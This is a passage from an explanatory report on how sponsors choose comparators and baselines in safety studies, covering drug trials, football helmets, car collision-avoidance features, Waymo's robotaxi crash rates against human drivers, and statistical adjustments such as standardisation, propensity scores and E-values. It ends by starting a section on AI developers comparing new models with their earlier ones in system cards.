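Lisa Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers have no validated way to detect these subtle biases, and called for assessment tools that take funding into account. Marking a trial down for its funding alone would penalise a company that had chosen a fair comparator as heavily as one that had not. Assessing the comparator's dose and relevance would address the problem more directly, but reviewers would need to know the disease and its treatments well.

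### Harms, surgery and consumer products

Much more of this evidence is about whether treatments work than about whether they are safe. Cochrane found only four papers on harms that it could pool. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.37 times as often as other studies (confidence interval 0.64 to 2.93). Cochrane calls the harms results "similar" and rates the evidence as very low quality. The quality rating is more useful than the word "similar", because the interval allows for anything from a third fewer favourable results to almost three times as many. An earlier, less cautious version of the review found that industry-sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

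Oostrom's method cannot yet fill this gap. Oostrom told Drug Discovery News, in *Sponsorship effect*, that the trial reports do not record side effects reliably enough.

Kemmeren and colleagues pooled nine studies of whether third-generation contraceptive pills cause more blood clots than second-generation ones. The odds of a clot with the newer pills were 2.3 times as high (1.7 to 3.2) in studies without industry funding and 1.3 times as high (1.0 to 1.7) in studies that companies had funded. Both groups of studies used the same type of pill as the comparator, so the choice of comparator does not obviously explain the gap. The studies were observational, so differences between the women who took each pill could have affected the results.

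The pattern is less consistent in surgery. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the plan for a review of abdominal surgery, lists 11 earlier analyses from various surgical fields. Five found a link between industry funding and positive results. The other six did not, and they included the only two based on systematic searches for trials. But *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, a review of spinal implants, cites an analysis of 100 trials in leading orthopaedic journals, in which about 85% of the industry-funded trials favoured the treatment under study, a significantly higher share than among the other trials.

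None of these counts includes helmets, cars or heated tobacco, and there is little evidence on consumer products. A count needs many studies with known funders, and isolating the effect of the comparator also requires tests of the same two products under different funders. Such tests are rare even in medicine outside psychiatry, according to Drug Discovery News. The Pittsburgh and Virginia Tech studies of the Revolution helmet come fairly close to this design, but they cover only one helmet, so they cannot show how often sponsors' comparisons favour the sponsor. An odds ratio from statin trials may not apply to helmets or cars.

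## Matching through study design

Researchers can largely ensure a fair baseline before they collect any data. The strongest method is to assign new units of both products at random, which suits helmets and pills but is rarely practical for cars. When random assignment isn't possible, researchers can still choose a comparator that differs as little as possible from the product.

### Two new helmets in the same season

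The Pittsburgh researchers compared helmets that differed in age, wear and users as well as in design. Buying new units of both models and assigning them at random before the season starts would directly address these differences. The FDA guideline calls such a comparison concurrent, meaning that both groups come from the same population and are followed over the same period. A shared period matters because rules, coaching and players' willingness to report symptoms can change from year to year.

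Researchers can randomise players or whole teams. If they randomise players within each team, wearers of both helmets face the same opponents and see the same athletic trainer. Randomising teams is simpler for the schools, but teammates' results tend to be alike, partly because some trainers diagnose more concussions than others. A trial of whole teams therefore needs more players, by a factor of

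1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of players per team and ρ measures how alike teammates' results are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). The table assumes 50 players per team, an invented ρ of 0.01 and an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the reduction is real.

| Baseline risk | True reduction | Players per group, randomising players | Players per group, randomising teams | Teams per group |
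|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 31% | 1,700 | 2,500 | 51 |
| 6.0% | 20% | 5,600 | 8,300 | 166 |
| 6.0% | 12% | 16,100 | 24,000 | 480 |

The first row uses the Pittsburgh result, and the last uses the earlier invented example in which wear explained most of the gap. The Pittsburgh study had 2,141 players in all, too few even for the first row.

A properly matched helmet trial would require the researchers to:

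- choose a comparator that schools could buy instead, and publish the choice before enrolling anyone;
- buy new units of both models through ordinary shops, so that neither maker can pick its best ones;
- randomise players within each team, after grouping them by age, position and earlier concussions;
- have the same people fit both models and recheck the fit equally often;
- count practices, games and, if sensors are available, head impacts;
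- have someone who does not know which helmet a player wore diagnose concussions;
- keep each player in the originally assigned group for the main analysis, even after a change of helmet.

Players will always know which helmet they have. But according to the FDA guideline, a blinded evaluator can often assess the results even when the rest of a trial is not blind. A doctor can examine players after they take their helmets off, without knowing which design they wore. Blinding the doctor does not help with players who hide their symptoms because they trust a new design.

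The Pittsburgh researchers gave ethical reasons for letting players choose their helmets. The ethical objection to assigning helmets is weaker when both models are new, certified and on sale, and nobody yet knows which protects better. Researchers could also recruit only schools that were already about to replace their helmets.

The trial also needs a record for every helmet, with its serial number, maker, model, size and production date. At the end of each season, staff would add its wear and any reconditioning, including who did the work and which parts they replaced. If the trial runs for three seasons, both models age together, so the researchers can see whether the difference between them changes with wear without deliberately giving players worn helmets.

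Such records are cheap and would have let the Pittsburgh researchers compare the Revolution with the newest of the older helmets. The records would not have made the two groups of players alike, because the players still chose their own helmets.

### The same car with and without a feature

Carmakers have often sold one model both with and without a safety feature, which gives researchers a comparator of the same shape and similar weight. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) used this approach to study optional collision-avoidance features on Volvos. A standard vehicle identification number does not show whether a car has these features, so Volvo supplied the numbers of the equipped cars. HLDI compared them with cars of the same model year and series that were not on Volvo's list. *Collision Avoidance Features* describes a similar analysis with five carmakers and insurers covering over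 80% of the US private passenger vehicle market.

The cars in such a comparison are nearly identical, but people who pay extra for a safety option may drive more carefully than those who don't. Carmakers also often sell several options as a package. The insurance analysis adjusted for the other features and for the driver's age and gender, but it couldn't adjust for caution, which insurance records don't measure.

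The largest comparison of this general kind comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers and the US road safety agency set up in 2018. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives its latest estimate for automatic emergency braking. Nine carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from 168 models, model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, used vehicle identification numbers to link those lists to police crash reports from 16 states, and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in the reports.

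The partnership had no mileage for most of these cars, so it used one type of crash to stand in for exposure. Emergency braking should stop a car from hitting the one ahead, but it should make little difference to how often another driver hits it from behind. The second type of crash therefore indicates roughly how much a group of cars was in traffic. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same data, gives the counts:

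- With emergency braking: 115,248 striking / 364,432 struck = 0.316
- Without it: 467,649 striking / 618,350 struck = 0.756

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, a 58% reduction. Adjusting for model year, vehicle type, driver age, weather and other factors lowered the reduction to 49%, so about nine points of the raw reduction came from something other than emergency braking. The later report has almost the same overall figure and adds results by severity.

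| Crashes in which the car hit the one ahead | Reduction with emergency braking | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

These figures are for cars built with the feature, whether or not the driver had switched it off. That is the right comparison for someone buying a car, but it probably understates the system's effect when it is on. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) identifies conditions in which equipped cars have more of these crashes than expected, such as on curves and wintry roads or with older drivers. It does not estimate the effect again.

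The partnership matches vehicles less closely than the insurance studies do. It adjusts for ten classes of vehicle, such as small SUVs, but does not pair identical models, so other differences between models could explain some of the effect. A study of General Motors cars by the University of Michigan's transport research institute, UMTRI, adjusted for the model. It found 57% fewer injury crashes with emergency braking, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). That is encouragingly close to 55.3%, although the two studies may define injury crashes differently. They also aren't independent, since General Motors supplied data for both and the institute advises the partnership.

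The partnership also checked its stand-in for exposure against real mileage, using odometer readings that carmakers supplied for 8.6 million vehicles. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) found that emergency braking reduced the crashes by 50% per mile, compared with 48% when estimated from crash data alone.

That method could overstate the benefit of emergency braking if cars that brake suddenly are hit from behind more often, because this would inflate the count of struck cars. In the mileage data, however, equipped cars had 6% fewer such crashes (confidence interval 1% to 10%). Correcting the 48% estimate for this would raise it to about 51%. A second analysis, which treated each vehicle separately, gave a wider interval that included the possibility of no effect.

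A more lasting difficulty is that the comparator disappears once a feature becomes standard, so a feature is best measured while its maker still sells the same product without it. About half of the crashed cars from model year 2019 still lacked emergency braking, but too few newer ones did for a direct comparison. For model years from 2020, the researchers worked out how crash risk had changed from year to year among older cars without the feature, and assumed that the trend continued.

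### What an independent data holder adds

Outsiders waited 641 days to see the mileages Tesla supplied for the Autosteer calculation. In the PARTS partnership, carmakers supply the equipment lists, police record the crashes, and MITRE holds the data and leads the analysis. This arrangement lets rivals pool records they would not show each other and prevents any single company from choosing the baseline for its own cars. According to NHTSA's web page *PARTS*, the US Department of Transportation pays the whole cost.

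The partnership has published modest results as well as flattering ones. For example, emergency braking designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5%.

Although the data are held independently, carmakers still influence which questions get studied. Every member has one vote, and all must agree before the partnership acts, so any carmaker can block a study. Carmakers' staff also help lead the research groups. To keep the results anonymous, the partnership requires models from at least three carmakers in each class of vehicle, so a buyer cannot learn whose braking system works best. Tesla is now listed as a data contributor, but it was not among the nine carmakers whose data produced the 49.1% figure.

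### Starting two drugs at the same time

Trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare side effects, so researchers also look for them in medical and insurance records. Comparing people who take a drug with people who do not works badly in these records, because most people who do not take the drug do not have the illness it treats. An arthritis painkiller might seem to cause heart attacks only because people with arthritis have more of them.

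The active-comparator, new-user design avoids much of this problem. Researchers pick two drugs that doctors prescribe for the same condition and find patients who started either one during the same period, excluding anyone who had taken either drug in, say, the year before starting. They describe each patient's health before the first prescription, because later measurements may already reflect the drug's effects. They count side effects in both groups from the day treatment began.

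An invented example shows why both groups must be new users. Suppose 1,000 people start an old drug, and 100 of them are sensitive to it. Each year the drug harms half of the remaining sensitive patients and 1% of the others, and everyone it harms stops taking it. In the first year it harms 59 people, or 5.9%. By the third year most of the sensitive patients have stopped taking it, and the drug harms about 21 of the remaining 907 people, or 2.3%. If researchers compare these third-year users with people just starting an equally dangerous new drug, the new drug will look 2.5 times as harmful.

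The mismatch can just as easily favour a sponsor, whose long-standing users would look safer than a rival's new ones. With helmets, the bias would run the other way, because an old helmet is likely to protect less than a new one. In both cases, the remedy is to start comparing the two groups at the same point in their use of the product.

The design does not assign patients to drugs at random. A doctor might have given Vioxx to patients with a history of ulcers and naproxen to the rest, so the two groups would have differed from the start. Researchers can adjust for such differences if they were recorded, for example with propensity scores, which estimate how likely each patient was to receive each drug. The design also cannot show how either drug compares with no treatment, so a study of new users of Vioxx and naproxen would have left open the same question as the VIGOR trial.

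### When past records are good enough

Sometimes a concurrent comparison is impossible or seems unethical, as when a disease is deadly and doctors already believe strongly in a new drug. The FDA guideline, known internationally as ICH E10, then allows researchers to use past records as the comparison, but only when the effect is dramatic and the disease has a predictable course. The outcome should also be objective, such as death, and researchers should know which other factors affect it. The European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, still lists the guideline as current.

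Where these conditions hold, the guideline recommends that researchers choose the past patients before comparing any results, and that those patients resemble the new ones in their illness, their care and the way doctors measured the outcome. If no single set of records is clearly best, researchers can use several and require the new treatment to beat the set with the best outcomes. The guideline also suggests that independent reviewers reassess the outcomes in both groups without knowing who received the treatment.

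The guideline puts before-and-after comparisons in the same category. Researchers must still estimate how a patient's condition would have changed without treatment, even though the patient's earlier condition may seem a perfect match. The Autosteer calculation had this weakness in addition to its missing mileage data, and a 39% drop is not large enough to make up for it.

### Trials that find no difference

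A well-matched comparator is of little use if the trial could not have detected a difference between the drugs. Finding that one drug works better than another shows that the trial could detect a difference, but finding no difference may mean either that both drugs worked or that neither did.

Under ICH E10, researchers need two kinds of evidence to tell these cases apart. Similar past trials must have regularly distinguished drugs that work from drugs that do not, and the new trial must resemble them in its patients, doses and quality. For some conditions, including depression and anxiety, the first kind is missing because drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo. The guideline's solution is to add a placebo group where this is ethical. If the old drug beats the placebo in the same trial, researchers know the trial could detect an effect.

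Past trials also limit the margin that researchers can set in a non-inferiority trial. Suppose the old drug reliably prevents at least 10 relapses per 100 patients compared with a placebo. If the margin were 12 relapses per 100 patients, a new drug that prevents none could pass a large enough trial. A margin of 5 would require the new drug to keep at least half of the old one's effect. The guideline does not explain how to calculate the margin. EFSPI, the statisticians' federation, criticises it as too vague on both the margin and the choice of active comparator.

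In safety studies, careless measurement can hide harm. Suppose 6% of players wearing one helmet get concussions, compared with 4% of those wearing another, which is a third fewer. If trainers also mistake ordinary headaches for concussions in another 4% of each group, the recorded rates become 10% and 8%, and the reduction appears to be only a fifth.

A finding of no difference is more informative when the same data have revealed other effects. PARTS found no statistically significant reduction in crashes where a car ran off the road among cars that only warned drivers when they drifted out of their lane (estimate 2%, interval −0.5% to 4.7%). The same records had shown a 49% effect for emergency braking, so they were good enough to reveal a large benefit. The result is still less certain than the interval suggests, because cars run off the road more often in rural areas, where being hit from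 behind is a less reliable measure of exposure.

### Putting the comparator on record

Researchers using any of these designs can still change their plans after seeing the data. Pre-registration limits this. For a safety comparison, the registered plan should specify the comparator's exact model or dose, the measure of exposure, the main outcome and the reasons for excluding participants. If the Pittsburgh researchers had registered such a plan, readers could have checked whether it justified excluding the 66 players whose removal made the result statistically significant.

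CONSORT 2025, the reporting standard for randomised trials that Hopewell and colleagues explain, makes such checks easier. Authors should give the registration number and date, and say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical plan. They should also report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons, and describe the funder's role in the design.

Under the standard, authors should also report how the comparator was actually delivered during the trial, how well participants kept to it and what other care each group received. These details could reveal that many patients in a drug trial had stopped taking the comparison drug, or that staff in a helmet trial had refitted one model more often than the other.

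CONSORT governs reporting and does not restrict the choice of comparator. Registering a trial with an excessive dose of the comparator would only fix that dose earlier. The companion standard for protocols asks researchers to explain their choice of comparator, so an ethics committee or funder can object while the dose can still be changed. Neither standard is written for nonrandomized comparisons such as Tesla's. A company can register those too, but if it already has the crash data, the registration date does not prove that nobody looked at the results first.

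## Matching through calculation

Many comparisons begin after people have already chosen their helmets or cars, when researchers can no longer match the groups by design. If they know how the groups differ, they can still adjust the baseline by calculation. The simplest method is direct standardisation, which reweights the comparator's rates so that its conditions of use match the product's:

adjusted baseline = Σ w_k × r_k

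Here k is a condition of use (such as a type of road), w_k is the share of the product's exposure in that condition, and r_k is the comparator's rate of harm there. The sum runs over all conditions.

Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 in cities, and do 30% of their driving on motorways. An automated system has 1.24 crashes per million miles overall, but does 90% of its driving on motorways.

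- Drivers' own mix: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 4) = 3.1
- System's mix: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.3

The system looks 60% better than the unadjusted baseline but only about 5% better than the adjusted one, because nearly all of its apparent advantage came from easier roads.

The 5% is an average, and the result can reverse when the mix of roads changes. The system would also reach 1.24 if it had 0.9 crashes per million miles on motorways, 10% better than people, and 4.3 in cities, 7.5% worse. Reweighting those two rates to human drivers' mix of roads gives 3.28, against 3.1 for people, so the system is 6% worse on that mix. Both calculations are correct, but the 5% describes the driving the system has done, while the 6% estimates what would happen if it took over everyone's driving.

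### Waymo's human baseline

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It has no manually driven taxi fleet for comparison, so it compares them with people who drive in the same places. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) explains how to build a baseline from those drivers' crash rates. All six authors worked for Waymo, but they used only public data, from police crash records and government mileage estimates for 2022. They left out motorways, lorries and motorcycles because the driverless taxis then open to the public were passenger cars on ordinary streets.

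Even the unit of counting can distort the result. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same record as each of them. Its rate will look twice as high, though, if researchers count crashes for the people and crashed vehicles for the robotaxi. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its robotaxis and human drivers.

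Scanlon and other researchers have collected rules of this kind in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. Waymo describes it as a consensus on best practice and says it is being made into an international standard. One recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash (Tesla's preferred form), because equal increases in miles per crash can hide unequal gains in safety. An increase from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25%, while an increase from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts it by 50%. Waymo has published an assessment of its own methods against the checklist, which is useful but not independent, since a Waymo researcher was also the checklist's lead author.

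### Crashes that people do not report

Until mid-2025, companies with driverless cars had to tell the US road safety agency about any crash that caused damage, however slight. Police records of human crashes are much less complete, so Scanlon and colleagues raised the human counts. If a share u of crashes goes unreported, then

actual crashes = reported crashes / (1 − u).

For injury crashes, the 32% estimate mentioned earlier gives a factor of 1.47. For crashes that only damage property, Scanlon and colleagues used both the earlier 60% estimate, which comes from surveys, insurance records and other sources, and an 84% estimate from cars fitted with recording equipment. These two published estimates give factors of 2.5 and 6.25, so choosing the higher one makes the damage-only baseline 2.5 times as high.

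Waymo avoids most of this uncertainty by emphasising injuries and airbag deployments. It applies the 32% correction to injury crashes and does not correct the counts of airbag crashes or serious injuries. But the 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

### Where and when the cars drive

A citywide average is a poor match for a taxi fleet that spends most of its time in busy districts, where crashes are more common. *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a study by Chen and other Waymo researchers, applies the standardisation formula to small areas within each city, weighting each area's human crash rate by the miles Waymo's cars drive there. The study also adjusts for time of day, since crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo's regular results include only the adjustment for place, because the public mileage data for small areas are annual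 averages.

In September 2026, Waymo published results covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June. The results combine data from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Adjusted human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
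| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo or its human-driven equivalent | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The correction for unreported crashes makes only a modest difference here. Without it, the injury baseline would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures are not corrected this way and show a reduction of the same size.

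The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance. Waymo includes a crash in this row only if a police report confirms the severity, and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. A few late reports could therefore noticeably change the percentage.

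The overall result has been stable. Waymo's study at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the newest data, Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared to an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

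The averages also combine every version of Waymo's software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so over a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. A new fault could take months to show in the averages. Waymo replies that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes for a precise comparison, and that it tests each version separately before release.

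### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims provide a baseline that does not depend on police reports. In a 2024 study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

An obvious weakness of the first baseline was that, like Tesla's US average, it included old cars. A follow-up study covering 25.3 million miles added a second baseline of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

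| Reduction in claims with Waymo | Compared with all cars | Compared with recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

The newer baseline hardly changed the result. Calculating from the percentages, we find that recent models had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Those differences are small compared with Waymo's advantage, but they would matter for a product with a smaller advantage. For example, a system with 25% fewer injury claims than the average car would have only about 6% fewer than recent models.

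Liability claims arise when someone seeks payment from the driver or the driver's insurer, so they mostly leave out crashes in which another car rear-ends a Waymo. That may be one reason the reductions in claims are larger than those in the crash data.

### The insurers' recount

The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), adjusted for under-reporting by removing minor crashes from the automated-vehicle count rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count. The researchers read companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and excluded those that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation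 engaged, only 22% were reportable or possibly reportable.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, which gives a relative risk of 0.32 (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), or a 68% reduction. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Even among the crashes they considered clearly reportable, the companies' reports mentioned police involvement in only 68%.

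The two human baselines for injury crashes agree closely in some cities but not in others. The middle column below omits Waymo's correction for unreported crashes so that Waymo's figures can be compared with those of Teoh and colleagues.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's baseline | Without the 32% correction | Teoh and colleagues' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
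| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues' baseline, even without the correction. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, which extends well beyond the city, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive. This probably explains most of the gap, although the two teams also used different years and boundaries. Waymo's weighting is the better match in principle, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on the adjustment. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, but its current rate of 0.67 is only 47% lower than Teoh and colleagues' baseline. Waymo publishes the miles and human crash counts for each small area, so outsiders can check the weighting, which they cannot do with Tesla's figures.

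Other differences remained after both teams' adjustments. In the IIHS data, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may therefore have driven more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that reflects more night driving, the missing adjustment for time of day makes Waymo look worse. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit or time of day, so they could not correct for either.

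When one group is much larger than the other, the precision of a comparison depends almost entirely on the smaller group. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the study compared 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles. By the formula given earlier, the standard error is √(1/64 + 1/900,509), or 0.125, and it would still be 0.125 with a tenth as many human crashes. Waymo makes the same point with its airbag data, where the interval barely changes once the human baseline exceeds 100 million miles.

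The objection is stronger for single cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer reportable crashes for Waymo, but this was based on 25 Waymo crashes, so the interval only just excludes no difference. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two Waymo crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

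Deaths are too rare for a firm result. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and Waymo does not yet report deaths separately. Its researchers have prepared baselines for later use. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers fatal crashes in 50 urban areas, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, adds baselines for freeways.

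For companies that don't publish their mileage, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead. This can show that a company's cars have an unusually high share of one kind of crash, but not whether they crash more often than people do.

### Sober drivers, taxi drivers and empty cars

Calculation can adjust the human baseline to match the roads robotaxis use, but the baseline still includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are now, and that a separate crash rate for sober drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In some of its other research, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. The average is a reasonable baseline for a city deciding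 whether to allow robotaxis, but it overstates the safety benefit for a careful driver deciding whether to take one instead of driving.

A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber needs a different baseline, the crash rate of human ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two services in San Francisco and found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers, a difference of 9%. But Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles in the study, so its true rate could have been anywhere from half to one and a half times the Uber rate. Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers cover enough kinds of crashes for a fuller comparison.

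Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Six of those 31 may have hurt someone, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the reduction in injury crashes, counting those of unknown severity, would have been 66% instead of 75%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction is about as large for airbag crashes as for injuries. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the result.

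Extra traffic could still cancel some of the benefit. At a relative risk of 0.18, injury crashes fall if more than 18% of robotaxi miles replace miles that people would have driven, and rise if fewer do. Waymo probably exceeds this threshold easily, since many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a car. Waymo itself uses the wrong threshold, arguing that robotaxis would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes.

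### Propensity scores

Standardisation works well for one or two conditions but becomes unmanageable with many. Six traits with four levels each make 4,096 combinations, most of which would contain few people or none. In 1983 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proposed reducing all the traits to a single number, the propensity score:

e(x) = probability of having the product, given traits x

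A typical analysis has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's score from the recorded traits, usually with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.
2. Match each user of the product with someone in the comparator group whose score lies within a set distance, called the caliper. People without a match drop out.
3. Check the balance, meaning whether the matched groups now have similar traits. A common measure is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers often accept values below 0.1. If the groups are still unbalanced, they revise the model and match again.
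4. Compare the outcomes.

Researchers can finish the first three steps without looking at the injury data, which makes it harder to pick the version with the most favorable result.

In an invented example, 500 older players have a 5% risk of concussion and 500 younger players have a 9% risk, whichever helmet they wear. If 70% of the older players and 30% of the younger ones wear the new helmet, their propensity scores, or probabilities of wearing it, are 0.7 and 0.3. The concussion rate is then 6.2% among players with the new helmet and 7.8% among the others, an apparent reduction of 21% even though the helmet has no effect. Matching players with the same score produces 150 pairs of older players and 150 pairs of younger ones, which removes the false effect because both helmet groups now have a concussion rate of 7%.

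Matching excludes 400 of the 1,000 players, so the result applies only to players like those who remain. If every older player had worn the new helmet, there would have been nobody to match them with, and no calculation could have separated the helmet's effect on them from the effect of their age. When the score combines several traits, matching makes the groups alike on average, but two matched people may still differ considerably because different combinations of traits can give the same score.

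The Pittsburgh researchers could have used propensity scores to adjust for the players' ages. Waymo cannot readily use this method because it requires a record for each person or car, including those that never crashed, and Waymo's human baseline consists of crash records and total miles.

### Differences nobody measured

No adjustment can correct directly for something that nobody recorded. A propensity score that includes a player's age and position will not balance the age of the helmets if that is missing from the data. Researchers can, however, calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain a result. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value for this purpose:

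E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the relative risk. If it is below 1, the calculation uses 1/RR instead. The Pittsburgh study's relative risk of 0.69 becomes 1.45, which gives an E-value of about 2.3. The end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.958, becomes 1.04, which gives an E-value of about 1.26.

The 2.3 means that a hidden factor could explain the whole 31% reduction if it was 2.3 times as common among players in the older helmets and also multiplied the risk of concussion by 2.3. A factor with a weaker link to the helmets would need a stronger link to concussion, and vice versa. The 1.26 is the corresponding figure for stretching the interval to include no effect. It would therefore take a fairly strong factor to explain away the estimate, but a weak one that was only 26% more common in one group and raised the risk by 26% could remove its statistical significance.

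Wear is an obvious possible explanation. Suppose worn helmets were 40% riskier than new ones, as in the earlier invented example. Even if every comparison helmet was worn and every Revolution was new, wear could not account for the entire result, because it would produce a risk ratio of 1.40, less than the 1.45 needed to explain it. But if every Revolution was new, the interval would reach 1 if only 11% of the comparison helmets were worn. The share of worn helmets in school inventories could easily have been higher than that.

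E-values address only confounding. They do not account for players who hide their symptoms or for the 66 players missing from the published comparison group. They also rise with the size of the reported effect, so a weak comparator raises them. The hypothetical protective product described at the start has an E-value of 3.4 against the worn old model and 1.7 against the new rival, but the higher value does not make the old model a better comparator.

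In the IIHS study, the end of the interval least favourable to Waymo is a relative risk of 0.40, which has an E-value of 4.4. Few differences between groups of drivers are that strong. The largest known mismatch is the 3.6-fold gap between the two San Francisco baselines. It probably makes the IIHS study underestimate Waymo's safety benefit, because Waymo drives more in the districts where people crash most.

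## AI developers comparing a new model with their earlier ones

AI developers can find a baseline more easily than Waymo, which has no manually driven taxis to compare with its robotaxis. Models also do not wear out, unlike the helmets in Pittsburgh, which had aged by unknown amounts before the study began. A company can therefore give its new model and an old one the same test on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, publish many such comparisons in system cards, which are reports that describe a model and the results of its safety tests.

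System cards usually compare a new model with the company's previous one. Like any test against a maker's older product, this measures only the company's own progress. The result depends on which earlier model the company picks, which version of that model it runs, and how it chooses the test prompts (the questions and instructions given to the models).

### Which predecessor

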